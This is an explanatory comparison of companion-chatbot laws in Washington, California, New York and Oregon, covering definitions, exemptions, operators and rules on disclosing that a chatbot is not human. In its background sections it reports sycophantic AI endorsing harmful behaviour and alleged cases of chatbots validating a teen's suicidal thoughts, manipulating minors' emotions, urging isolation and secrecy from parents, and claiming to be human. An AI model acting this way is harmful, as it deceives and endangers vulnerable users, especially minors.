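# Washington's HB 2225 compared with the companion chatbot laws of California, New York and Oregon

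## What are companion chatbots, and which state laws govern them?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with its user as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Four US states, Washington, Oregon, California and New York, regulate these products through six statutes. Washington and Oregon have one each, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York each have one statute already in force and a newer one for minors (people under 18), which their governors signed in September and October 2026. All six place their duties on the operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users in the state.

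### Persona and memory

Companion chatbots often have names and personalities, and they sustain exchanges that can resemble real relationships, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. An exchange with a customer-service bot, by contrast, ends once the bot has answered the question. Companion chatbots run on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Operators turn the model into a companion mainly by adding a persona and a memory.

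The persona is a description of a character's name, age, temperament and way of talking. The model receives this description together with the user's message and replies in character. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as products whose makers market such personas as friends, lovers, mentors or therapists. Users can usually shape the character's looks and behaviour. Some of the apps also send unprompted pictures, voice messages and notifications, which prolongs the contact.

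The persona makes the character seem the same every day, but a language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The app therefore stores what the user has told it, such as an exam on Thursday or a quarrel with a sister, and adds the relevant pieces to the model's input the next time. On Friday the chatbot can then open with a question about the exam. This memory gives the user and the character something like a shared past.

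Flattery strengthens users' bond with chatbots. Developers tune their models on human feedback, which tends to favour agreeable answers, and this produces what researchers call sycophancy. In a March 2026 *Science* article that the Assembly committee cites, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than people did. Users came to trust the sycophantic systems more and wanted to use them more.

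ChatGPT and Gemini, which OpenAI and Google market as general assistants, also write in the first person, use emotional language and can draw on earlier chats, and the committee concludes that they can be companion chatbots too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". A student can ask it for help with an essay and later confide in it in the same window. The statutes define companion chatbots differently, so they differ in how far they cover such assistants.

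Suppose a companion app has a character with a name and a cheerful manner. The app stores what users tell it and occasionally asks, unprompted, how they are feeling. A 15-year-old and a 40-year-old in Seattle both chat with the character from 18:00 to 22:00 every evening. The operator has quite different legal duties to each of them, and those duties change if either user moves to Portland, Los Angeles or New York City.

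### The deaths and lawsuits behind the laws

Many teenagers, like the 15-year-old, use AI companions. A survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's safety online, found that 72% of teenagers had used one, as the Future of Privacy Forum reported in autumn 2025. The Assembly committee gives a lower figure of roughly half, with 24% using one at least weekly and 11% daily, based on a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general. Both sources' figures are more than a year old, so present use may well be higher. The weekly and daily figures are more relevant here because the lawsuits mostly concern young people who used a chatbot for months.

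Many users benefit from these products. Researchers quoted by the committee describe comfort during stress or loss, and company without judgment. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. These benefits help explain why none of the six statutes bans companion chatbots outright.

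A series of deaths moved legislators to act. Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died by suicide in Colorado in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after he formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and a judge allowed the case to go ahead, but it settled without a verdict on what part the chatbot played.

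The later cases involved a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The Assembly committee also lists a 17-year-old in Georgia who died that June after confiding in ChatGPT, which led to another suit. These accounts come from the plaintiffs. The cases mattered to the drafting of the laws because a statute that covered only apps sold as virtual friends would have missed Raine's case, the best known.

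Officials and companies acted before most of the statutes existed. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children and told the children to hide this from their parents. Character.AI had announced in October that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive an alert when its system detected acute distress. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it harmed children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026).

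### How the six statutes came about

A state statute has little effect unless someone can sue an operator for violating it. Usually that is the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue in the state's name and ask a judge to order the operator to stop and to pay a penalty. A legislature can also let injured people sue for themselves, which is called a private right of action. Users and parents can then bring claims even when the attorney general has other priorities. The six statutes differ on whether to grant this right, and it was the main point of dispute at the signing in Washington.

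New York legislated first. Governor Kathy Hochul worked with lawmakers to put rules for AI companions into the state budget, as WSKG reported in May 2025 in *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*. Legislators voted on the rules as part of a budget bill, so there is no separate tally for them. The rules became Article 47 of the state's General Business Law and took effect on 5 November 2025. Article 47 requires a notice that the chatbot is not human and a crisis protocol for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. It covers all users and has no special rules for minors. Only the attorney general can enforce it, a difference from California that the law firm Morrison Foerster highlights for operators in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

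State Senator Steve Padilla of San Diego wrote California's SB 243. Megan Garcia testified for it at several hearings, and after Adam Raine's death Padilla wrote to every legislator urging them to pass it. The Assembly passed the bill 59-1 on 10 September 2025 and the Senate 33-3 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Padilla's office presented it as the first law of its kind in the country (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*). New York had enacted Article 47 five months earlier, so SB 243 was first only in its rules on minors. The law also gave injured individuals a right to sue. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits of operators.

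On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for instance, encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom objected that this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. His objection has some force, because a language model's output varies between conversations, and even an operator that had taken every sensible precaution would struggle to show that a harmful reply was not foreseeable. Newsom promised to work on a new bill for 2026.

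Governor Bob Ferguson requested Washington's HB 2225, and Representative Callan was its lead sponsor. In the opening findings of Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lawmakers acknowledged that companion chatbots can offer accessible emotional support. They also found that the chatbots, unlike social media or video games, can imitate empathy, affection or intimacy, and that minors run a greater risk of emotional dependency. The Senate passed the bill 43-5 on 6 March 2026, and the House gave final approval 74-21 on 11 March. The 21 votes against are the most that any of these laws received in a standalone final vote.

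Ferguson signed HB 2225 on 24 March and linked it to teenagers in distress who had turned to chatbots before ending their lives. The law treats a violation as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private lawsuits as well as action by the attorney general. The Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked for a partial veto, arguing that private lawsuits would define the standards and leave companies that try to comply unsure what the law requires, as Axios reported in *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*. Ferguson signed the bill unchanged.

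Dwight Holton, who runs the crisis hotline operator Lines for Life, helped bring the issue behind Oregon's SB 1546 to Senator Lisa Reynolds, a pediatrician, according to Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon*. Holton told legislators that volunteers on the youth line every day have to convince young people in crisis that they are not AI. Another witness, the researcher Mandy McLean, said that social media captured attention, while AI systems "engage the human attachment system".

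Legislators introduced Oregon's SB 1546 on 2 February 2026, and the Senate passed it 26-1 on 19 February. The House amended it and passed it 52-0 on 4 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026). The Senate approved the amended version 28-2 on 5 March, according to the roll calls in PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026). Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill on 31 March. Like SB 243, it lets injured individuals sue.

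California's promised follow-up law nearly went to voters instead of the legislature. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure. Child-safety and civil-society groups attacked its content and objected to OpenAI writing its own rules, and the two partners halted the effort. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119. That summer, a coalition of trade associations under the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators cut back duties the coalition considered overly prescriptive. In the final votes, the bill passed the Senate 39-0 and the Assembly 64-4.

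On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI backed, as one of 13 bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, builds on SB 243 and revives parts of the vetoed AB 1064 with a softer test. Operators are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against listed kinds of harmful output, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. AB 1064 would have based liability on what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of. Most of the duties in Adam's Law do not start until 1 July 2027.

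New York's second statute, Article 48, regulates the design of the product. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it on 27 January 2026, Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and Attorney General Letitia James helped to develop it, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars operators from providing minors with a dozen "unsafe AI companion features", including outputs that suggest the chatbot is alive or has a personal relationship with the user. The Business Council of New York State called the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and warned that it would in effect shut minors out of essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Newsom had made much the same complaint about AB 1064. The New York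 Senate nonetheless passed the bill unanimously on 4 June, and the Assembly did the same the next day.

Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the prohibited categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. The attorney general enforces the law and can issue regulations under it, and much of that uncertainty may last until she does. Article 47 also remains in force.

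| Statute | Signed | In effect | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 47 (New York) | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Notices and a crisis protocol for all users |
| SB 243 (California) | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Notices, a crisis protocol and some rules for minors |
| HB 2225 (Washington) | 24 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Notices, a crisis protocol and a bar on manipulating minors emotionally |
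| SB 1546 (Oregon) | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Notices, a crisis protocol with clinical standards and rules for minors |
| Adam's Law (California) | 10 September 2026 | Most duties from 1 July 2027 | Child safety: risk assessments, default settings, parental controls, audits |
| Article 48 (New York) | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A ban on unsafe companion features for minors |

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026: the four above plus Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force then, and the rest start in 2027. The survey appeared nine days before Newsom signed Adam's Law and eight weeks before Hochul signed Article 48. It lists New York among the states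 without heightened protection for minors, which will no longer be true on 1 January 2027.

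## Which chatbots and companies does each law cover?

The six statutes contain four basic definitions of a companion chatbot. California's two laws share a definition that covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. Washington's HB 2225 covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Oregon's SB 1546 and New York's Article 47 cover systems whose design simulates a relationship through three particular behaviours. New York's Article 48 covers nearly every chatbot that runs on generative AI. The invented companion app falls under all six laws. General assistants, shop bots, tutors and game characters fall under some of them, but in several cases the wording doesn't settle whether a law applies.

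### Definitions based on what a chatbot can do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by three conditions. To qualify, a chatbot must have a natural language interface, so that people can write or speak to it in ordinary language. It must give adaptive, human-like responses. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Adam's Law, California's other companion chatbot law, adopts the same definition by reference.

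A chatbot's capabilities determine whether it is covered, even if its operator never meant to build a companion. The law firm ZwillGen contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. But SB 243 does not define "social needs". In September 2025, a coalition of trade associations led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, asked whether a chatbot that plays the interviewer in a mock job interview meets a social need. It also asked whether a model that draws on a user's earlier queries can "sustain a relationship". The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), records both questions, but legislators passed the bill without answering them.

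Washington's definition repeats most of California's but omits its reference to social needs. A chatbot qualifies in Washington if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes California's version as slightly wider, because "social needs" may cover additional systems. This is plausible, since in California a lasting relationship is arguably only one example of how a chatbot can meet social needs. A chatbot that comforts a lonely person for an evening but doesn't remember the conversation the next day might therefore qualify in California, but it would not in Washington.

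Washington's definition probably covers more products in practice than California's, at least before its exemptions are applied, because many chatbots now have a memory. A fitness chatbot that stores a user's progress for months and answers in a friendly tone may well sustain a relationship, which is enough in Washington. In California, a court would also have to find that the chatbot could meet the user's social needs. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warn in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* that Washington's definition could arguably cover many commonly used chatbots as long as they recognise users between sessions.

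### Definitions based on three behaviours

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship, or companionship. The system must do this by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue about the user's personal matters. Article 47, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), lists the same three behaviours. Both statutes join them with "and", so neither covers a chatbot that lacks one of them.

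The invented app occasionally asks users, unprompted, how they are feeling. If its operator removed that feature and let the character discuss feelings only when the user raised them, the app could fall outside SB 1546 and Article 47, even with the same persona, memory and four-hour evening conversations. The 40-year-old would then lose the notice and the crisis protocol in Portland and New York City but keep them in Seattle and Los Angeles.

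How much the operator would have to remove depends on what counts as unprompted. Suppose the 15-year-old writes that she has failed an exam, and the chatbot gives advice on resits and then asks whether she is feeling low. Oregon's law covers the question only if it is not a direct response to the user's input, and the operator could argue that it is a direct response. New York's wording covers questions that "go beyond a direct response", which fits a follow-up question better.

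New York's definition also lists intimate, romantic and platonic relationships only as examples, so a simulated mentor or therapist could qualify. Oregon's list is exhaustive, so a simulated mentor would qualify only if the relationship counted as platonic or as companionship.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls Oregon's test behaviour-based because the system must actually behave in these ways. The behaviours must also be part of a design that simulates a relationship. Neither statute specifies whether "designed" refers to the developer's purpose or to how the finished product works. The distinction could matter when a user steers a general assistant into months of intimate conversation that its developer never planned. In a lawsuit, the hidden instructions that set the chatbot's tone and the company's advertising would be obvious evidence under either interpretation.

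### Article 48's broader definition

Article 48 applies to any "covered AI companion". The text that the New York State Senate passed defines this as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The system does not have to seem human, store anything about the user or touch on emotions. The term also includes any AI companion under Article 47, New York's older law, but the cross-reference leaves out that law's list of exemptions. A product exempt from Article 47 may still fall under Article 48.

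The definition is broad, but Article 48 regulates only chatbots that have at least one of the listed unsafe features, and an operator may provide those features to users it has properly established are adults. The definition matters most for widely used products that have some of these features, such as a memory for personal matters. Their operators must find out users' ages or switch the features off for everyone in New York.

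### Exemptions

Legislators narrowed these definitions by exempting certain types of product. The exemptions differ even where the definitions are nearly identical.

| Type of product | California (both laws) | Washington | Oregon | Article 47 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt if this is its only use | Exempt if this is its only use, unless it sustains a relationship and elicits emotion | Exempt if this is its sole purpose | Exempt if this is its sole use | Exempt if this is its sole purpose and it cannot respond on other topics |
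| Productivity, research and technical help | Exempt if this is its only use | Same condition as for customer service | Exempt if this is its sole purpose | Exempt if its main design and marketing are for this | Exempt if this is its sole purpose and it cannot respond on other topics |
| Video game characters | Exempt if limited to the game | Exempt if limited to the game | Exempt if limited to the game | No exemption | No exemption |
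| Voice-controlled speakers | Exempt unless they sustain a relationship or elicit emotion | Exempt unless they sustain a relationship or elicit emotion | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption |
| Education | No general exemption | Exempt if narrow, tied to a curriculum and without open-ended companionship | Exempt if this is its sole purpose | No exemption | No exemption |
| Patient care | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if this is its sole purpose, in a care facility | No exemption | No exemption |

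Washington exempts business tools, but a customer-service or productivity bot loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship across multiple interactions and produces outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses. Pinto and Nalaschi point out that the relationship condition repeats the law's definition of a companion chatbot, so any bot that needs the exemption already meets the first condition for losing it. The outcome then depends on emotional responses, which HB 2225 does not define. Read literally, the second condition would cover a message refusing a refund, because it predictably makes customers angry. A court would probably look for something closer to attachment, since the legislature's findings are about emotional dependency, but operators cannot rely on that yet.

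In Washington and California, a smart speaker loses its exemption if it does either of two things, because the laws join them with "or". Washington's business exemption uses "and" instead. Oregon's speaker exemption has no such condition, so the seller of a stand-alone device marketed as a talking friend could try to claim it.

Oregon has the widest exemption for business and professional software. It covers customer service, financial services, education, business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research and technical assistance, no matter how fluently the software converses. It is also the only such exemption that includes patient and resident care, but that care must be "in a facility", so the exemption does not cover a therapy app that someone uses on a phone at home.

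Oregon exempts software that "operates solely for the purpose of" an exempt activity, while California exempts a bot that "is used only for" certain purposes. Both limits are hard to apply to a language model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* observes that chatbots often serve several purposes at once, and that a support tool may also answer general questions or drift into wider conversation. California's wording is harder on operators because it depends on how the bot is used. A customer who confides in a furniture shop's bot about a divorce is using it for something other than customer service. Oregon's wording gives the shop more room to argue that one customer's conversation did not change the software's purpose.

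New York's two laws set different limits. Article 47 exempts any system that is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so an exempt system can have secondary uses. Article 48 exempts similar tools only if they are unable to respond on topics outside their purpose. A bot built on a general language model will often write a poem or discuss football if a user asks, unless the company has restricted it.

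The game exemptions in California, Washington and Oregon require a character to keep to the game and stay away from mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct and unrelated subjects. In California and Washington, the character must be unable to discuss these subjects. In Oregon, the software must not "respond to input" on them. On a literal reading, a game in Oregon could lose its exemption even for answering a player's suicidal message with a hotline number. California also defines a video game as a game played on an "electronic amusement device" that either has its own screen or is made for use with a television or computer monitor. It is doubtful whether a phone fits that definition. Washington avoids the problem by also exempting gaming applications.

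### Who counts as an operator

*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, confirms that the operator responsible for a chatbot is the organisation that offers it to the public, even if another company built the language model. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* warns businesses of the same thing under SB 243. If a shop licenses a bot from a software supplier and puts it on its website, the shop is the operator. It may have to renegotiate its contract with the supplier, because only the supplier's logs may show how many crisis referrals the bot has issued.

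The supplier can also be an operator. Washington's definition includes anyone who "controls access" to a companion chatbot, and Oregon's includes anyone who controls one. A supplier that runs the bot on its own servers and can cut off the shop's access fits both definitions fairly well. A company that only provides the underlying model fits them less well. HB 2225 lists developers separately from operators when it defines users, which suggests that developing a chatbot does not by itself make a company its operator. Washington's phrase could also cover an app store, since it controls access to the apps it distributes, and nothing in HB 2225 rules this out.

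California's SB 243 places its duties on the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available, while the state's later Adam's Law refers to the person who makes a companion chatbot available. On services where users publish their own characters, SB 243's wording points to the company that runs the service. The wording of Adam's Law could in theory also cover a user who wrote a character, though the law's duties, such as risk assessments and parental controls, make sense only for the company.

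Adam's Law also excludes colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only for educational settings, and employers that offer one only to their staff for work. The education exclusion does not cover high schools or commercial tutoring companies. An operator that determines users' ages and bars children avoids most of the law's duties.

New York's definitions cover a business's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners that provide the chatbot, so a company cannot easily avoid the duties by moving the product into a separate subsidiary. Washington and Article 47 limit "user" to people who use the chatbot for personal purposes, which excludes workplace tools.

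None of the definitions exempts small companies or requires the operator to have an office in the state. Coverage depends on where the users are, which under Article 48 means their physical location. If the Seattle 15-year-old opens the app on a trip to New York City, the operator must follow New York's rules during her visit.

### Five products under the definitions

The invented app is the easiest of the five products to classify. The other four are a general assistant such as ChatGPT, a shop's support bot that stores details about returning customers, a tutoring bot for school subjects, and a game character that runs on a language model.

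| Product | SB 243 and Adam's Law | HB 2225 | SB 1546 | Article 47 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant | Probably | Probably | Open | Open | Yes |
| Shop's support bot | Probably not | Open | No | No | Yes, unless it cannot respond on other topics |
| Tutoring bot | Open | No if tied to a curriculum, otherwise open | No if it only teaches | Probably not | Probably |
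| Game character | No if limited to the game, otherwise open | No if limited to the game, otherwise probably | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Coverage of general assistants matters most, because they have many users and because of Adam Raine's death. In California, the evidence that the law covers them has grown. The September 2025 analysis of SB 243 contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions, which could suggest that the bill excluded the general models, but it also recorded a complaint from TechNet's coalition that the definition included them. By July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read the definition as including them. TechNet objected again, because the same rules would apply to a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work. Legislators then put the definition into Adam's Law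 unchanged. A company will now have difficulty arguing in court that legislators did not mean to include general assistants.

Still, an assistant is covered only if it can meet social needs. One that has no memory, answers coldly and declines personal conversation would have a reasonable defence. ChatGPT in its usual form would not, given its memory and the way Sam Altman has promoted it. The exemption for productivity tools does not help, because people also use ChatGPT for other purposes. OpenAI's position in Washington is much the same, and perhaps slightly worse, because it cannot use the social-needs defence there.

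In Oregon and under Article 47, the assistant's developer has better arguments against coverage. ChatGPT can store personal details and keep up a personal dialogue, but the plaintiff or the attorney general would also have to show that it asks unprompted emotional questions and that its design simulates a relationship. In New York, the developer could also argue that it designs and markets ChatGPT mainly for research and efficiency. Altman's remarks would weaken that argument, although the exemption requires only that efficiency and research be the primary purpose. Someone who regularly uses ChatGPT as a companion may therefore have fewer protections in Oregon than in California. Article 48 clearly covers general assistants, since they give ongoing, adaptive answers and can respond on any topic.

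The shop's support bot is exempt in Oregon and under New York's Article 47 if it only handles customer service. California's exemption should normally apply too, but Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* raises a doubt. Its example is a virtual hotel concierge that helps guests book rooms, which is customer service, but also has a congenial personality and recognises repeat guests, which might meet their social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise asks whether repeated contact with customers could amount to a sustained relationship. These concerns matter more in Washington, where the exemption expressly depends on relationship and emotion. A bot that looks up an order number and answers in a neutral tone is exempt there, but one that greets a customer by name, asks after her new baby and says how much it has missed her probably is not.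 Many shops will want a bot somewhere between the two, and its status is less clear.

Whether the tutoring bot is covered depends largely on whether it keeps to the lesson. Washington exempts narrow tools for school or instructional settings that serve specific, curriculum-aligned objectives, provided they do not offer open-ended companionship. A bot that drills fractions and steers every other subject back to fractions qualifies. If it chats about a pupil's weekend and encourages them after a bad day, it may lose the exemption. HB 2225 also does not specify whether a bedroom where someone does homework is an "instructional setting". Oregon exempts educational software more broadly. California has no exemption for the tutor as a product, so coverage depends on whether a patient, friendly tutor can meet a pupil's social needs. New York's Article 48 covers the tutor unless its operator can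 present it as pure research or technical assistance and has made it unable to respond on anything else.

A game character with pre-written lines raises few problems, since it does not adapt and is not generative AI. If a blacksmith in a role-playing game runs on a language model but can talk only about swords and quests, California, Washington and Oregon exempt it. If players can tell it about their depression, the exemptions no longer apply, and coverage depends on the general definitions. Washington's definition probably covers the blacksmith if it can recall earlier conversations. The definitions in Oregon's law and Article 47 probably do not, unless it also asks players about their feelings unprompted and discusses the players' own lives rather than their characters' lives. Article 48 has no exemption for games, and its unsafe features include posing as a fictional character who is human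 or alive, which roughly describes the blacksmith.

### The lobbying over scope

Technology companies have disputed these definitions since the first Californian bill. When the Computer & Communications Industry Association testified on SB 243 in July 2025, its state policy manager, Aodhan Downey, said the bill "casts too wide a net" and would apply strict rules to everyday tools not intended as companions (CCIA, 2025). The association did not oppose every rule, but wanted legislators to narrow the bill's scope and leave oversight to the attorney general.

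Amendments of 4 September 2025 gave the industry part of what it wanted by exempting smart speakers and video games, among other changes that weakened the bill. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, partly because it said chatbots in games were "already interacting problematically with kids". It also criticized the speaker exemption, which it linked to Amazon's Alexa. That criticism seems overstated because the final text does not exempt speakers that form relationships or elicit emotion. TechNet's coalition welcomed the attempt to narrow the bill but still called the definition overbroad. The coalition did not get an exemption for general-purpose models, which would have mattered most to its side.

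Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared that year's bills in six other states, namely Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled Oregon's SB 1546, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. The exemption could release Google and Meta from the rules for chatbots they build into their existing products. Google voiced support for the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

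Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply full bill texts and then use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. Google did not respond to the outlet's questions about the exemptions or its role in drafting. Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on individual provisions and has been "consistent on what they want to see". The similar wording in five states makes some coordination likely, and Bagchi's description is compatible with such coordination. Google's public support and suggested changes show that it tried to influence the bills, but not that it wrote them.

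NetChoice, another technology trade association, argued that a state bill's definition of a "conversational AI service" was broad enough to cover customer-service bots, tutoring tools and medical triage assistants. It also objected that the bill's exemption for services on "a narrow and discrete topic" gave companies no workable standard.

None of the four laws exempts a chatbot because it is part of another service. Each law therefore applies the same coverage tests to Meta's chatbots on Facebook and Instagram as to a stand-alone companion app.

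## When must a chatbot say that it is not human?

Washington and New York require operators to tell every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and again every three hours. In California and Oregon, operators have to notify an adult only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and they never have to repeat that notice. Washington, Oregon and California have further notice rules for minors. Only Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human regardless of the user's age. Research so far gives little reason to expect that the notices will make users less attached to a chatbot, and two researchers warn that the notices could hurt people who are already isolated.

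### Notices for adults

Washington's HB 2225 requires the operator to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human, both at the beginning of the interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the notice rule in Article 47, sets the same interval but requires the opening notice only once a day. Someone who opens the app ten times a day for a few minutes therefore gets one notice in New York, but ten in Washington if each visit counts as a new interaction.

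New York's notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. Washington's must also state that the chatbot is artificial, so Washington's wording works in both states. Neither law prescribes a format, though New York expressly allows a spoken notice, which suits voice calls with a character. A court could find that "at least every three hours" requires a new message even if a banner stays on the screen throughout the conversation, so a careful operator will send one.

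California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they are interacting with a human. Oregon's law omits the word "misled" and requires a notice only if a reasonable person would believe this. In practice, the two tests should usually lead to the same result.

The condition matters most for an app that already labels itself as AI. Suppose the invented companion app always shows the words "AI character" next to the character's name, and its sign-up page explains that a computer program writes the messages. A reasonable adult would then know they are talking to a program, so the operator owes no notice in California or Oregon. The label doesn't have to meet the statutory standard for notices, as long as it keeps a reasonable adult from mistaking the character for a human.

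A label in small print may not be enough. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that Character.AI and Claude displayed their AI labels in small type in January 2026. It suggests that the companies may have chosen small type to keep users immersed while technically meeting transparency rules. If users can easily miss the label and the character talks about its flat and its job, a reasonable person might well be misled. The same could happen if a user asks the character whether it is real and it answers yes. California and Oregon don't prohibit that answer to an adult, but it can create a new duty for the operator to give notice.

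Companies that built their product for California will therefore have to change it for Washington. Morgan Lewis's *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that compliance with SB 243 is enough, partly because Washington requires the notice in all contexts. An operator that wants one version for all four states could follow Washington's rule for adults in each of them.

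### Notices and break reminders for minors

Washington shortens the interval for minors to one hour. The rule applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", so an adult who uses a chatbot made for teenagers should get the hourly notices too. HB 2225 doesn't require the notice to suggest a break.

In Oregon, an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must disclose that the output is artificial, even if nobody would think otherwise. At least once every three hours of interaction, it must repeat this disclosure and remind the minor to take a break.

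California's SB 243 has much the same rule for users the operator knows are minors, but only until the end of 2026. It requires a reminder every three hours "by default", which suggests that the operator may let users switch it off. Oregon's text doesn't include the phrase "by default".

Adam's Law drops the fixed interval. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must tell them that they are interacting with AI and reinforce this "periodically during extended interactions". It must also provide usage reminders. The disclosures must use language and a format that suit a child, and be designed so that a child can be expected to notice and understand them. A line of legal text that met SB 243's standard could fail this one. The operator must decide how often "periodically" means, and may learn only in a lawsuit that its interval was too long.

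The change also appears to leave a six-month gap in California's special notices for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's notices for minors without a delayed date, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. The replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. Read literally, this means that minors will have only the conditional notice that adults have from 1 January to 30 June 2027, unless another statute fills the gap. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this, and an operator that has already built the three-hourly reminder would gain little by removing it for six months.

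SB 243 also requires operators to warn users, wherever they can open the service, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". Adam's Law leaves this requirement in place. The warning doesn't depend on the user's age or on whether anyone would be misled, so adults see it too. It is probably more useful to parents than to teenagers. Washington, New York and Oregon have no such rule.

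New York requires no separate notices for minors. Article 48 restricts what a chatbot may express to them and leaves Article 47 in force, so a 15-year-old in New York gets the same notices as an adult.

### One evening in four states

The 15-year-old and the 40-year-old both use the companion app from 18:00 to 22:00. Suppose that the app labels itself clearly as AI, that the operator knows both users' ages, and that neither has opened the app earlier that day. The notices then fall due at these times:

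| City and period | 15-year-old | 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, from 1 January 2027 | 18:00, 19:00, 20:00 and 21:00 | 18:00 and 21:00 |
| New York City, already in force | 18:00 and 21:00 | 18:00 and 21:00 |
| Portland, from 1 January 2027 | One notice with no set time, most naturally at 18:00, and a break reminder with a notice at 21:00 | None |
| Los Angeles, until 31 December 2026 | Same as in Portland | None |
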